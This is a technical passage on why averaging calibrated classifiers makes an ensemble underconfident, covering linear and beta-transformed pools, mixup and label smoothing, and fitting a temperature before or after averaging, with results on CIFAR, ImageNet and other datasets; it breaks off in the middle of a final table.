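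This is exactly twice 0.0288, the amount by which averaging improved the Brier score. Krüger (2026) proves in *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* that the factor of two holds for the Brier score and a large family of related scores, provided each member's average score matches what its own forecasts imply. Half of the underconfidence comes from the better score and half from the less confident predictions, so averaging calibrated members can't improve the Brier score without making the averaged predictions underconfident. The NLL doesn't belong to this family, and its two parts are unequal in the example, at 0.071 and 0.062.

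### Linear pools of calibrated forecasts

Statisticians knew about this problem before ensembles of neural networks became common. In *Combining probability forecasts*, Ranjan and Gneiting (2010) showed that any weighted average of calibrated probability forecasts is uncalibrated if it gives positive weight to at least two forecasts that sometimes differ.

The DC formula gives a short proof that the average of calibrated forecasts is not calibrated if any two of them sometimes differ. Each calibrated forecast has a DC of zero, but the differences make the double sum positive, so the average has a negative DC. The proof does not assume that the forecasters have independent information or are equally good.

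Stone proposed the linear pool in 1961. In 1995 Dawid, DeGroot and Mortera asked whether a combined forecast can ever be the correct probability given all the experts' reports, when each expert reports the correct probability given what that expert knows. A linear pool with positive weights cannot achieve this unless the experts always report the same probability. Hora proved in 2004 that a mixture of two different calibrated forecasts of a continuous quantity, such as temperature, is uncalibrated.

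*Combining Predictive Distributions* (Gneiting and Ranjan, 2011) brought these results together and showed that pooling calibrated forecasts produces one that is too wide, so outcomes fall in its tails less often than predicted. The argument uses the probability that each forecast gave to values up to the one that occurred. If a forecast is calibrated, these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a variance of 1/12. The pool's probability is the weighted mean of its members' probabilities. Since these aren't perfectly correlated, their mean has a smaller variance, and the pool's values bunch towards the middle.

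An average of single-number forecasts can be accurate because their errors partly cancel. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) recounts that in 1906 Francis Galton found the average of 787 guesses of an ox's weight remarkably close to the truth, and reports that equally weighted averages of forecasts are still hard to beat. The average guess was much more reliable than a typical individual one, but if each person had also given a range of plausible weights, pooling the ranges would not have made them narrower.

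The theorem concerns the probability of a single event. With several classes, it applies to each class separately, so the average of classwise-calibrated members isn't classwise calibrated unless they always give the same probabilities. Averaging can preserve top-label calibration even when the members differ. For example, if two members always give 0.7 to the same class and differ only in how they divide the other 0.3, their average has the same predicted class and confidence as each of them.

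### The beta-transformed pool

Ranjan and Gneiting proposed a correction that keeps the average but then passes it through a curve:

$$p = B_{\alpha,\beta}\Big(\sum_i w_i p_i\Big)$$

Here $B_{\alpha,\beta}$ is the cumulative distribution function of the beta distribution, which rises from 0 to 1 as its argument does. With $\alpha = \beta = 1$ it is a straight line and leaves probabilities unchanged. When $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are equal, values above 1 make the function S-shaped and push probabilities away from 0.5, while values below 1 pull them towards 0.5. Unequal values allow different corrections for high and low probabilities.

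For $\alpha = \beta = 3$ the curve is $10x^3 - 15x^4 + 6x^5$. In the example, it leaves the average of 0.5 unchanged and raises the average of 0.8 to 0.942, almost exactly the 0.941 needed. One estimates $\alpha$, $\beta$ and the weights from past forecasts and outcomes. A simpler correction of this kind is to fit a single temperature to the averaged prediction.

Gneiting and Ranjan tested the extension to continuous quantities in a simulation with three forecasters. Each had one shared and one private piece of information, and reported the correct distribution given both. The three forecasts had typical standard deviations of 1.73 to 1.79, while the linear pool's was wider, at 1.94, and the beta-transformed pool's was narrower, at 1.57. On 500 test cases, the linear pool's NLL was 1.922, better than the best forecaster's 1.992 but worse than the transformed pool's 1.886.

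### Why the overall class frequencies stay correct

Wu and Gales prove that averaging preserves one form of calibration, a minimum requirement they call global calibration. A classifier is globally calibrated if its mean probability for each class, taken over all inputs, equals how often that class occurs. If every member meets this requirement, so does the ensemble, because the ensemble's mean probability for a class is the mean of the members' mean probabilities, each of which equals the class's frequency.

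This doesn't contradict Ranjan and Gneiting's theorem, which concerns calibration at each predicted probability. Global calibration puts all cases into a single group, where errors in opposite directions can cancel. In the example, the average prediction for label 1 has a mean of 0.34 × 0.8 + 0.34 × 0.2 + 0.32 × 0.5 = 0.5, and label 1 occurs half the time. But label 1 occurs in 94.1% of the cases where the average prediction is 0.8, and in 5.9% of those where it is 0.2. These errors are equal in size and opposite in sign, so they cancel in the overall mean. Checking the overall class frequencies therefore can't reveal that an ensemble is underconfident.

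### When averaging helps calibration

The DC formula also shows when an average is well calibrated. The members must be overconfident by just enough to offset their disagreement. To see this in the example, suppose the classifiers still receive the same signals and are right 80% of the time, but state a different confidence:

| Confidence of each classifier | ECE of each classifier | ECE of the average |
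| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.70 | 0.100 | 0.164 |
| 0.80 | 0 | 0.096 |
| 0.90 | 0.100 | 0.028 |
| 0.941 | 0.141 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 0.190 | 0.033 |

Averaging makes calibration worse in the first two rows and better in the last three. The average is perfectly calibrated when each classifier's confidence exceeds its accuracy by 14 percentage points.

This explains how ensembles came to be known for good calibration. Rahaman and Thiery note that the early studies mostly averaged overconfident networks. They reproduced this situation with ResNets trained on all of CIFAR-100, and then calibrated each network separately before averaging:

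| | ECE of individual networks | ECE of the ensemble |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Networks as trained (overconfident) | 9.8% | 5.9% |
| Networks calibrated separately | 2.1% | 13.2% |

Averaging raised accuracy from 70.8% to 78.4% in both cases. If the 13.2% is all underconfidence, the gain in accuracy accounts for 7.6 points of it, and most of the rest comes from lower confidence. Even the 5.9% in the top row is probably underconfidence, which would mean averaging overcorrected. Rahaman and Thiery report that in all their experiments the best correction for an ensemble was to raise its confidence.

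Wu and Gales also found that ensembles of calibrated networks were underconfident on CIFAR-100. Without recalibration, their ensembles of ten networks had an ECE of 11.6% for LeNet, the small network whose confidence Guo and colleagues had found close to its accuracy, and 1.6% for a 121-layer DenseNet. This pattern fits the argument that averaging lowers confidence, because networks that start out overconfident can lose some confidence without becoming underconfident. The review *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) still describes deep ensembles as the standard to beat, but notes that their apparent advantage narrows once the members are calibrated.

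### Networks trained on blended images

Some training methods make the members underconfident even before averaging. Mixup, a common one, blends two training images and their labels in the same random proportion. An image that is 70% cat and 30% dog gets the label "0.7 cat, 0.3 dog". Few of the labels are certain, so the network learns to make moderate predictions. This can correct overconfidence in a single network, but averaging then lowers confidence further.

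Rahaman and Thiery trained networks with mixup on only 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. In the results below, the Brier score is the version summed over classes:

| | Accuracy | NLL | Brier score | ECE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One network | 66.5% | 1.03 | 0.463 | 7.0% |
| Average of 30 networks | 70.7% | 0.961 | 0.431 | 13.9% |

Accuracy and both proper scores improved, while the ECE doubled. A seven-point change on 10,000 test images is too large to be noise. Mixup was useful here, since a single network trained without it had an ECE of 20.7%.

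The ECE also grew with the number of networks, quickly at first and then more slowly. The DC formula suggests why. With equal weights, and a mean squared difference $\delta$ between any two members, the double sum has $M(M-1)$ terms of size $\delta/M^2$, so it comes to $(1 - 1/M)\,\delta$. Four members therefore produce three quarters of the largest possible shift. The formula applies to DC with two classes, not to ECE with ten, but the measured values follow the same pattern closely if the largest possible rise is set at 7.0 points:

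| Networks | ECE | Rise compared with one network | 7.0 × (1 − 1/M) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 7.3% | – | – |
| 4 | 12.4% | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| 8 | 13.4% | 6.1 | 6.1 |
| 15 | 13.9% | 6.6 | 6.5 |

Using a smaller ensemble would therefore not avoid the problem, because most of the damage comes from the first few members.

Other ways of producing members gave similar results. Rahaman and Thiery, again using mixup but with the full training sets, tested dropout and SWAG, a method that draws sets of weights from a bell-shaped distribution centered on the weights from the end of a training run. On CIFAR-100, averaging raised the ECE from 4.9% to 9.1% for dropout and from 3.3% to 5.5% for SWAG. On CIFAR-10, it rose by about one percentage point for each method.

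### Softened labels and unchanged labels

In *Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation can Harm your Calibration*, Wen, Jerfel and colleagues (2020) reached the same conclusion with larger networks and full training sets. They tested independently trained networks, dropout, and BatchEnsemble, whose members share most of their weights. Adding mixup made all three kinds of ensemble more accurate but worse calibrated on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Their reliability diagrams for CIFAR-100 show that the single network and the ensemble were both overconfident without mixup. With mixup, both were underconfident, the ensemble more so than the single network.

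"Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation Can Harm Your Calibration" attributes the underconfidence of ensembles trained with mixup to soft labels, not to altered images. Label smoothing, which moves some probability from the true class to the others without changing the image, also damaged the calibration of ensembles, especially when it moved 20% or more. AugMix, which distorts images but leaves their labels alone, did not cause underconfidence. Adding mixup to AugMix in a BatchEnsemble raised the ECE from 1.0% to 1.7% on CIFAR-10 and from 3.0% to 4.2% on CIFAR-100. The evidence from ImageNet is much weaker, since mixup raised the ECE there only from 2.0% to 2.1%.

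Wen and colleagues therefore use mixup only where the network is overconfident. After each pass through the training data, they compare confidence with accuracy for each class on held-out images. In the next pass, they apply mixup only to classes whose confidence is at least as high as their accuracy. Cats and dogs, which are hard to tell apart, received mixup in more than 80% of the passes, and cars and ships in fewer than 10%. Combined with AugMix, this method lowered the ECE to 0.45% on CIFAR-10 and 2.35% on CIFAR-100, with almost the same accuracy as ordinary mixup.

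On artificially corrupted images, such as blurred or noisy ones, their mixup ensembles kept a low ECE. Networks tend to become overconfident on such images, so the extra loss of confidence helped. However, Rahaman and Thiery found the opposite for CIFAR-10 images with added noise, where averaging raised the ECE from 6.6% to 15.1%. They had trained their networks on only 1,000 images with strong mixup, and the networks were probably still underconfident on the noisy images. Whether averaging helps therefore depends on whether the members are overconfident or underconfident on the images being classified.

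More varied members can improve calibration. *Diverse Ensembles Improve Calibration* (2020) trained each member with a different kind of image distortion, mixed in some undistorted images, and reported better accuracy and calibration on both ordinary and unfamiliar data. This is compatible with the DC formula, in which more disagreement means a larger loss of confidence. When members are overconfident, a larger loss can improve calibration, as long as it doesn't make the ensemble too underconfident.

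*Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025) found the same effect outside image classification. Its ensembles for forecasting El Niño had a worse ECE than almost all of their members. The effect may also become more common in image classification, because the recent networks that Hekler and colleagues studied are underconfident even before averaging.

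## Fitting one temperature, before or after averaging

When the two classifiers in the example agree, their average should rise from 0.8 to 0.941. Temperature scaling can make this correction with a single number. Guo and colleagues proposed it in 2017 as a simpler form of Platt scaling, an older method for two classes that multiplies a classifier's score by one fitted number and adds another. Temperature scaling drops the added number and multiplies every logit by $1/T$:

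$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

With logits of 0 and 1.39, the second class has a probability of 0.8 at $T = 1$, 0.667 at $T = 2$ and 0.941 at $T = 0.5$. To fit the temperature of a trained network:

1. Run the network on the validation set and save the logits and the true classes.
2. For a candidate $T$, divide the saved logits by $T$, apply the softmax and compute the NLL.
3. Try other values of $T$ and keep the one with the lowest NLL.
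4. From then on, divide the logits of every new input by this $T$.

The network's weights stay as they are, and the network has to process the validation set only once, so the fit takes little computation.

Dividing the logits by a positive temperature doesn't change which is largest, so the predicted class and the accuracy stay the same. With three or more classes, though, it can change which of two inputs has the higher confidence. The predictions (0.50, 0.49, 0.01) and (0.45, 0.275, 0.275) have confidences of 0.50 and 0.45. At $T = 0.5$ these become 0.51 and 0.57, because the top two probabilities in the first prediction are nearly equal.

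### Why a search finds the best temperature

The NLL is easier to analyse as a function of $\beta = 1/T$. For $n$ validation cases with logits $z_{i,k}$ and true classes $y_i$, it is

$$L(\beta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \Big[-\beta z_{i,y_i} + \ln \sum_k e^{\beta z_{i,k}}\Big]$$

Brom and Weigang give its first two derivatives:

$$L'(\beta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \Big(\sum_k p_{i,k}\,z_{i,k} - z_{i,y_i}\Big), \qquad L''(\beta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \text{Var}_{p_i}(z_i)$$

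Here $p_i$ is the prediction at the current temperature, and $\text{Var}_{p_i}(z_i)$ is the variance of the logits when each class is weighted by its predicted probability. A variance is never negative, so the NLL is convex in $1/T$ and a search can't get stuck in a false minimum. The NLL isn't convex in $T$ itself, because it flattens out at high temperatures, but it still has only one minimum.

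At the best temperature the slope $L'$ is zero, so the average logit of the true class equals the average expected if the predicted probabilities were correct. If a network is overconfident, the true classes have lower logits on average than its probabilities imply. The slope is then positive, so $\beta$ should fall and $T$ should rise.

With two classes the condition becomes more concrete. Let $m_i$ be the difference between the larger and the smaller logit, $\text{conf}_i$ the confidence, and $c_i$ 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The condition for the minimum is then

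$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i m_i\,(c_i - \text{conf}_i) = 0$$

The fitted temperature balances overconfidence against underconfidence. Predictions with a large difference between the logits get the most weight, and those with equal logits get none. Errors at different levels of confidence can cancel, so the fitted temperature doesn't guarantee calibration at each level.

Researchers find the minimum in several ways. Rahaman and Thiery try 100 temperatures between 0.01 and 10, each about 7% higher than the last. Fredsgaard and Schmidt use L-BFGS, which estimates the curvature from the slopes at successive points. Brom and Weigang keep $\beta$ between 0.05 and 20 and use Newton's method, which repeatedly subtracts $L'/L''$ from $\beta$.

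They need such limits because the NLL may have no minimum. If the network classifies every validation case correctly, raising its confidence always lowers the NLL, so the search keeps lowering the temperature towards zero. This can easily happen when an accurate classifier has a small validation set. At a temperature near zero, the network would be almost certain of every answer, including its mistakes on new data.

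### Four ways to treat an ensemble

An averaged prediction has no logits of its own, but its logarithms can take their place. Adding a constant to all logits doesn't affect the softmax, so for a single network the logarithms of the probabilities give the same result as the original logits. For any vector of probabilities $p$, scaling by $T$ therefore means

$$S(p,T)_k = \frac{p_k^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

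At $T = 0.5$, temperature scaling squares the probabilities and divides each square by the sum of the squares, so the average (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) becomes (0.60, 0.38, 0.02). A probability of exactly 0 stays 0 at any temperature. Rounding turns most of Jev's predictions into 1.00 for one option and 0 for the rest, which scaling cannot change, so Brom and Weigang leave Jev's predictions unscaled.

With this definition, a temperature can go inside or outside the average. Rahaman and Thiery distinguish four procedures:

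| Procedure | Final prediction | What the temperature is fitted to |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A: average only | mean of $p_m$ | – |
| B: calibrate each member, then average | mean of $S(p_m, T_m)$ | each member's own NLL |
| C: one shared temperature inside the average | mean of $S(p_m, T)$ | the ensemble's NLL |
| D: average, then fit one temperature | $S(\text{mean of } p_m,\; T)$ | the ensemble's NLL |

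B is often called calibrate-then-pool, and D is often called pool-then-calibrate. C and D need validation data that no member has trained on, but in B each member can have its own validation set.

D never changes the ensemble's predicted class, but B and C can. Suppose three members give class 1 probabilities of 0.99, 0.3 and 0.3. Their average is 0.53, so the ensemble predicts class 1. Applying a temperature of 0.5 to every member before averaging changes the probabilities to almost 1, 0.155 and 0.155. Their average falls to 0.44, so the ensemble predicts class 0. As the shared temperature in C approaches zero, each member puts all its probability on one class and the average becomes a majority vote. At very high temperatures, the ensemble predicts the class with the highest average logit.

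The NLL stays convex in $1/T$ for each separate fit in B and for D, where the logarithms of the averaged probabilities serve as a single set of logits. In C, the logarithm is applied to an average of several softmax functions, and the proof of convexity fails. A validation set of two cases can show the problem. In the first case, one member gives the true class a probability of 0.99995 and the other gives it 0.27. In the second case, both give it 0.525. As $T$ falls, the ensemble's NLL reaches a minimum of about 0.52 near $T = 2.5$, rises to a peak of about 0.60 near $T = 0.33$, and then falls towards 0.35. A search that only moves downhill from $T = 1$ would stop near $T = 2.5$ and miss the lower values at small $T$. A grid search would not, and Rahaman and Thiery report that they found it more robust and faster.

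C and D also give different probabilities at the same temperature. If two members give a class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, a temperature of 0.5 gives 0.84 under C and 0.90 under D. D recalibrates the average one-to-one, so its refinement error doesn't change. C averages different probabilities at each temperature, so its refinement error can go up or down.

### The temperature in the example

The two classifiers are already calibrated, so fitting a temperature to each one separately gives $T = 1$, and B is the same as A. A and B both leave the ensemble underconfident.

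In D, the averaged prediction is 0.5 when the classifiers disagree. The two logits are then equal, so these cases don't affect the fit. When the classifiers agree, the averaged prediction is 0.8, or odds of 4 to 1, while the true odds are 16 to 1. Scaling turns odds of 4 into $4^{1/T}$, which equals 16 at $T = 0.5$, so the prediction becomes 16/17, or 0.941.

In C, the same temperature raises each classifier's confidence from 0.8 to 0.941, which is just enough overconfidence to offset the effect of averaging. The average is 0.941 when the classifiers agree and still 0.5 when they disagree.

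| Procedure | Temperature | Confidence when they agree | ECE | NLL | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | – | 0.8 | 0.096 | 0.429 | 0.131 |
| B | 1 for each | 0.8 | 0.096 | 0.429 | 0.131 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.941 | 0 | 0.374 | 0.118 |
| D | 0.5 | 0.941 | 0 | 0.374 | 0.118 |

The calibration error has disappeared, and the remaining Brier score of 0.118 is all refinement error.

A third classifier of the same kind would make C and D give different results. When all three agree, the probability that they are right is 64/65, or 0.985. When they split two to one, the probability that the majority is right is 0.8. At a temperature of one third, D gives 0.985 and 0.771, which is nearly correct. C can give the majority at most two thirds when the vote is split, however low the temperature, because it averages two votes for the majority with one against. This limit matters less if the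 members share many of their mistakes, because a split vote is then weaker evidence for the majority.

### Results on CIFAR-100

Rahaman and Thiery compared A, B and D using ResNets trained on all of CIFAR-100. The Brier score here is the sum over classes.

| | Accuracy | ECE | NLL | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single networks, as trained | 70.8% | 9.8% | 1.17 | 0.411 |
| Single networks, calibrated | 70.8% | 2.1% | 1.07 | 0.396 |
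| A: average only | 78.4% | 5.9% | 0.782 | 0.308 |
| B: calibrate, then average | 78.4% | 13.2% | 0.859 | 0.331 |
| D: average, then calibrate | 78.4% | 3.4% | 0.770 | 0.303 |

Calibrating the members improved all three of their scores but worsened all three of the ensemble's, because it removed the overconfidence that had been offsetting the effect of averaging. D did best, but its NLL was only 0.012 below that of the plain average, whereas averaging had lowered NLL by 0.39 compared with single networks. D's ECE of 3.4% is too large to be noise on 10,000 test images, so one temperature didn't fully calibrate this ensemble.

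The correction was more valuable for ensembles of 30 networks trained on small datasets:

| Dataset | Images | ECE, A | ECE, D | NLL, A | NLL, D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 13.9% | 4.9% | 0.961 | 0.916 |
| CIFAR-100 | 5,000 | 17.8% | 2.1% | 1.911 | 1.787 |
| Retina photographs | 5,000 | 4.9% | 2.9% | 0.641 | 0.637 |
| Imagenette (ten ImageNet classes) | 1,000 | 18.2% | 3.5% | 0.753 | 0.638 |
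| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 500 | 8.4% | 2.1% | 0.351 | 0.306 |

Most of these networks were trained with mixup, which tends to make them underconfident, so the plain averages needed a large correction. C performed about as well as D. Replacing the mean with a median, or with a mean that leaves out extreme predictions, did not consistently help.

For CIFAR-10 the validation set had only 50 images, and the ECE of 4.9% varied between validation sets with a standard deviation of 2.9 points. In a separate comparison, Rahaman and Thiery took the 50 images from the 1,000 available for training. Accuracy fell from 70.7% to 69.9%, but the NLL still improved from 0.961 to 0.910. They also tried fitting the temperature on the training images, which would have left all 1,000 for training, but got no satisfactory results. That is unsurprising, since a network is usually much more accurate on images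 it has already seen.

A temperature fitted after averaging also works when the ensemble is large. On CIFAR-10, D gave an ECE of 3.4% with four networks and 3.2% with fifteen, although the ECE of the plain average grows with the number of networks. In *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?*, the same procedure corrected the underconfidence of ensembles forecasting El Niño and removed their deficit in NLL and Brier score at short forecast ranges.

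### Ensembles that needed little correction

Wu and Gales tested ensembles of ten networks on CIFAR-100, with four architectures and 5,000 validation images. They applied the temperatures either before averaging, with a separate one for each member, or after averaging, as in D.

| | ECE: none | ECE: before | ECE: after | NLL: none | NLL: before | NLL: after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
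| LeNet | 11.6% | 3.2% | 2.2% | 1.974 | 1.964 | 1.929 |
| DenseNet, 100 layers | 2.5% | 2.1% | 1.8% | 0.670 | 0.691 | 0.685 |
| DenseNet, 121 layers | 1.6% | 1.6% | 1.6% | 0.631 | 0.631 | 0.632 |
| Wide ResNet, 28 layers | 3.2% | 1.9% | 1.8% | 0.623 | 0.613 | 0.612 |

The "before" columns probably belong with C, although they look like B. Single LeNets had an ECE of only 2.9%, so calibrating each one on its own would have left the ensemble about as underconfident as before. The ensemble's ECE was instead 3.2%, which suggests that Wu and Gales chose the members' temperatures to suit the ensemble.

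LeNet, whose members were nearly calibrated, gained the most from fitting a temperature after averaging. Members of the 121-layer DenseNet had an ECE of 9.4%, but averaging had already removed most of their overconfidence, and fitting a temperature afterwards did not help. Results on CIFAR-10 were similar. Fitting one temperature after averaging reduced the ECE of the LeNet ensemble from 9.2% to 1.2%, while the other three ensembles started below 0.7% and hardly changed.

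As expected, applying temperatures before averaging changed accuracy by up to 0.04 percentage points on CIFAR-100, and applying a temperature after averaging left it exactly the same. Only the first procedure can change the predicted class, but this had almost no practical effect here.

Wu and Gales also averaged the four architectures with equal weights, each of them represented by an ensemble of ten. The weak LeNets made the result very underconfident:

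| | ECE | NLL |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No temperature | 15.5% | 0.724 |
| Calibrate each architecture, then average | 12.2% | 0.695 |
| Average, then fit one temperature | 2.0% | 0.604 |
| Do both | 2.2% | 0.626 |

Calibrating the ensemble members first and then their averaged prediction gave a worse NLL than calibrating only the averaged prediction. A final temperature can restore the ensemble's overall confidence, but calibrating the members has already changed how much each one contributes to the average.

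### Why the fit uses NLL

Wu and Gales also fitted their temperatures by minimising the ECE on the validation set, which can make the NLL worse. With the 100-layer DenseNet, the ECE on the test set fell from 2.5% to 1.8%, but the NLL rose from 0.670 to 0.685. Fitting to the NLL instead can't raise the NLL on the validation set, because $T = 1$ is one of the candidates, so with 5,000 validation images a rise this large on the test set would be unlikely.

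Fitting the temperature by minimising the NLL instead of the ECE still improves calibration, because a temperature leaves the refinement error unchanged and can lower the expected NLL only by lowering the calibration error. This calibration error covers the probabilities of all classes, whereas the usual ECE covers only the largest probability.

The ECE is also harder to minimise because it jumps when a change in temperature moves predictions across the edges of bins. There may be several local minima, and their positions depend on the bins. With 5,000 validation cases, confidences around 0.9 and 15 bins, noise alone gives a perfectly calibrated classifier an ECE of about 1.2%, close to the values Wu and Gales were trying to minimise for the better networks.

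A few confident errors, perhaps caused by wrong labels in the validation set, can push up a temperature fitted with NLL. The Brier score is a reasonable alternative because it is bounded. Brom and Weigang warn against fitting a temperature to the losses from decisions that people will base on the probabilities. They recommend making the probabilities correct first, then using those losses to choose the threshold for acting.

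### Images, graphs, tables and text

Most of the evidence so far comes from images. Fredsgaard and Schmidt repeated the comparison on four kinds of data: CIFAR-10 images, 4,110 graphs in two classes (the NCI1 dataset), the Covertype table and news articles in four classes. Their ensembles had four members for images and graphs and eight for the other two. They compared A, B and C, fitting every temperature to the NLL. These are the results with 5% of the training data held out from all members:

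| | ECE, A | ECE, B | ECE, C | NLL, A | NLL, B | NLL, C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Images | 0.009 | 0.013 | 0.005 | 0.134 | 0.136 | 0.133 |
| Graphs | 0.028 | 0.048 | 0.039 | 0.440 | 0.443 | 0.443 |
| Table | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.086 | 0.086 | 0.086 |
| News articles | 0.021 | 0.042 | 0.021 | 0.235 | 0.242 | 0.234 |

Fredsgaard and Schmidt conclude that fitting one temperature for the ensemble is better than fitting one for each member. The reason is clearest on the news articles, where B reduced the members' average ECE from 0.038 to 0.016 but doubled the ensemble's from 0.021 to 0.042. On the table, B did no harm, perhaps because the members disagreed little: averaging reduced their error rate only from 3.49% to 3.35%.

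The case for C over A is weaker. C almost halved the ECE on images, but the NLL barely changed anywhere, and the ECE on graphs got worse. The graph ensemble probably had little miscalibration to correct. The test set contains only 822 graphs, and with 15 bins even a perfectly calibrated classifier would get an ECE of nearly 0.03, about the same as the uncorrected ensemble's. The validation set had about 164 graphs, too few to estimate the temperature precisely, so the fit could easily make good calibration worse. When Fredsgaard and Schmidt held out half of the graphs, the members had less data to learn from and the plain average was much worse, with an ECE of 0.086. C then lowered the ECE to 0.041 and the NLL from 0.559 to 0.478.

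They also varied the size of the validation set. Holding out 20% of the CIFAR-10 training images raised the ensemble's error rate from about 4.1% to 4.7%, and better calibration could not make up for this. Very small sets made the fit unstable. C raised the average NLL from 0.129 to 0.544 with 50 images and to 1.05 with 100, though in both cases the NLL varied enormously between runs. A few runs with extremely low temperatures could explain this. An ensemble with an error rate of 4.1% classifies all 50 images correctly about 12% of the time, and the NLL then has no minimum. With 250 images the problem disappeared, and C lowered the ECE from 0.009 to 0.006. In most settings, holding out between 1% and 5% of the training images worked best.

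In a smaller test, with one run per dataset, Fredsgaard and Schmidt compared C with D. The two gave nearly identical best temperatures, NLL and ECE. They prefer C because it lets them check each rescaled member. For someone who only needs the ensemble's predictions, D seems the better default because its NLL has a single minimum, it doesn't change the predicted classes, and it requires only the averaged probabilities.

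A temperature may be unnecessary if training already takes the ensemble into account. Fredsgaard and Schmidt trained some ensembles with joint early stopping, which ends the training of all members once the NLL of their average on the validation set stops improving. Fitting a shared temperature afterwards brought no consistent benefit. The largest change in NLL, from 0.223 to 0.213 on images, could be due to chance. Joint early stopping let the members train past their individual best points, which generally made each of them worse calibrated. If they became overconfident, as networks tend to with longer training, this would offset the effect of averaging in the same way as a low temperature in C. But early stopping doesn't fully make up for worse training. The image ensembles from the temperature experiments, which used a different training method and a penalty on large weights, had an NLL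 of about 0.13 even without a temperature.

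## Why methods are compared after fitting a temperature to each

Fitting a temperature lowered the NLL of the averaged prediction in the example from 0.429 to 0.374. Competing methods often differ by less than this. On ImageNet, for instance, Ashukha and colleagues found that an ensemble of fifty independently trained networks had an NLL only 0.017 below that of an ensemble of ten. One method can therefore look better than another just because its temperature happens to be better. For this reason, Ashukha and colleagues argue that researchers should compare log-likelihoods only after giving each method its best temperature.

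### A fault that one number can remove

Multiplying the weights of a network's last layer by a constant multiplies every logit by that constant, which is the same as changing the temperature. Training with NLL therefore also tunes the temperature, but it does so for the training images, which a large network classifies almost perfectly. That temperature may be far from optimal for new images. Mixup, label smoothing and the penalty on large weights also shift the confidence, and researchers often choose these settings to improve accuracy.

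Averaging also lowers confidence, and lowers it more when the members disagree more. The variety among members that makes averaging useful can therefore worsen a method's raw score.

A raw NLL or Brier score thus includes error in overall confidence, which anyone with a few hundred labelled examples can usually correct. The rest is mostly refinement error, which no recalibration can lower. Someone who plans to fit a temperature before using a method cares only about the error that remains afterwards.

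In this argument, each method gets its own global temperature, a single number used for all inputs and all classes.

### A reversal in the example

Suppose we compare a single new classifier with the average of the original two. Its signal matches the label 85% of the time, and it outputs a probability of 0.85 or 0.15. It is calibrated, so its best temperature is 1. Its NLL is 0.85 × 0.163 + 0.15 × 1.897 = 0.423, and its Brier score is 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.1275.

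| | Best temperature | NLL, raw | NLL, fitted | Brier, raw | Brier, fitted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New classifier | 1 | 0.423 | 0.423 | 0.1275 | 0.1275 |
| Average of the original two | 0.5 | 0.429 | 0.374 | 0.131 | 0.118 |

The new classifier is slightly better before temperature scaling, but once each method has its best temperature, the average is better on both scores and by a wider margin.

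Giving both methods the same temperature would not make the comparison fair, because the winner would depend on which temperature one picked:

| Temperature for both | NLL, new classifier | NLL, average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 1.042 | 0.446 |
| 0.5 | 0.551 | 0.374 |
| 1 | 0.423 | 0.429 |
| 2 | 0.481 | 0.525 |

The average scores better, despite being right only 80% of the time to the new classifier's 85%, because it separates the 68% of cases in which it is right 94.1% of the time from the 32% in which it can only guess. The new classifier has the same confidence in every case. The average is the better choice for someone who can pass the doubtful cases to an expert, but someone who needs an answer every time and can't check any of them should prefer the new classifier. Fitting a temperature doesn't settle that choice, because it changes neither method's accuracy.

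Like NLL and the Brier score, the plots some papers use to show accuracy among predictions above a confidence threshold have this problem. With a threshold of 0.9, none of the raw average's predictions would be kept, while 68% would be kept at a temperature of 0.5. Ashukha and colleagues recommend ranking predictions by confidence and keeping a fixed share from the top instead, which makes the curve less sensitive to temperature. With two classes, temperature then has no effect because it doesn't change the ranking.

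### The calibrated log-likelihood

Ashukha and colleagues call the log-likelihood at a method's best temperature the "calibrated log-likelihood". They estimated it using the five random splits of the test set described in the first section, fitting the temperature on each half and scoring the other. Each split scores every test image once, and no image influences the temperature used to score it, which keeps the estimate from being inflated. Averaging over the five splits reduces the noise from how the test set is divided, but not the noise from having only 10,000 test images.

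The fitted temperature adds very little noise of its own. Near its minimum, the expected NLL is approximately a parabola in $\beta = 1/T$, with a curvature of $L''$. If the scaled probabilities are roughly correct, a value of $\beta$ fitted on $n$ cases has a variance of about $1/(nL'')$. The expected increase in NLL from missing the best value is then

$$\frac{1}{2}\,L'' \cdot \frac{1}{nL''} = \frac{1}{2n}$$

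With 5,000 images in each half this is 0.0001, far below the differences that researchers care about.

Fitting the temperatures changed some of the study's conclusions. Several of the methods it compared build an ensemble around a single trained solution. Variational inference learns a mean and a spread for every weight and draws random weights from that distribution. The K-FAC Laplace method estimates the spread from the curvature of the loss around a trained network's weights. Before temperature scaling, these two methods and dropout often had better log-likelihood than one ordinary network. After temperature scaling, the ordinary network came close to all three on CIFAR-10 for every architecture except VGG, an older design with 16 layers. Much of the three methods' apparent advantage had come from a better overall level of confidence, which the ordinary network could get by fitting a temperature.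 On CIFAR-100, independently trained ensembles moved into first place for two architectures once every method had its best temperature.

### Cropped images on ImageNet

The clearest reversal in the study comes from test-time augmentation on ImageNet. Ashukha and colleagues took ensembles of 50-layer ResNets and gave each member a different random crop of the image, sometimes mirrored, instead of the usual centre crop. The number of passes through the networks stayed the same. Accuracy improved but the raw log-likelihood got worse, so a comparison on raw scores would have favoured the centre crop.

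The calibrated scores favour the crops, provided that the ensemble is large enough. These are NLL values, so lower is better:

| Networks | Calibrated NLL, centre of image | Calibrated NLL, random crops | Error rate, centre | Error rate, random crops |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 0.823 | 0.855 | 21.2% | – |
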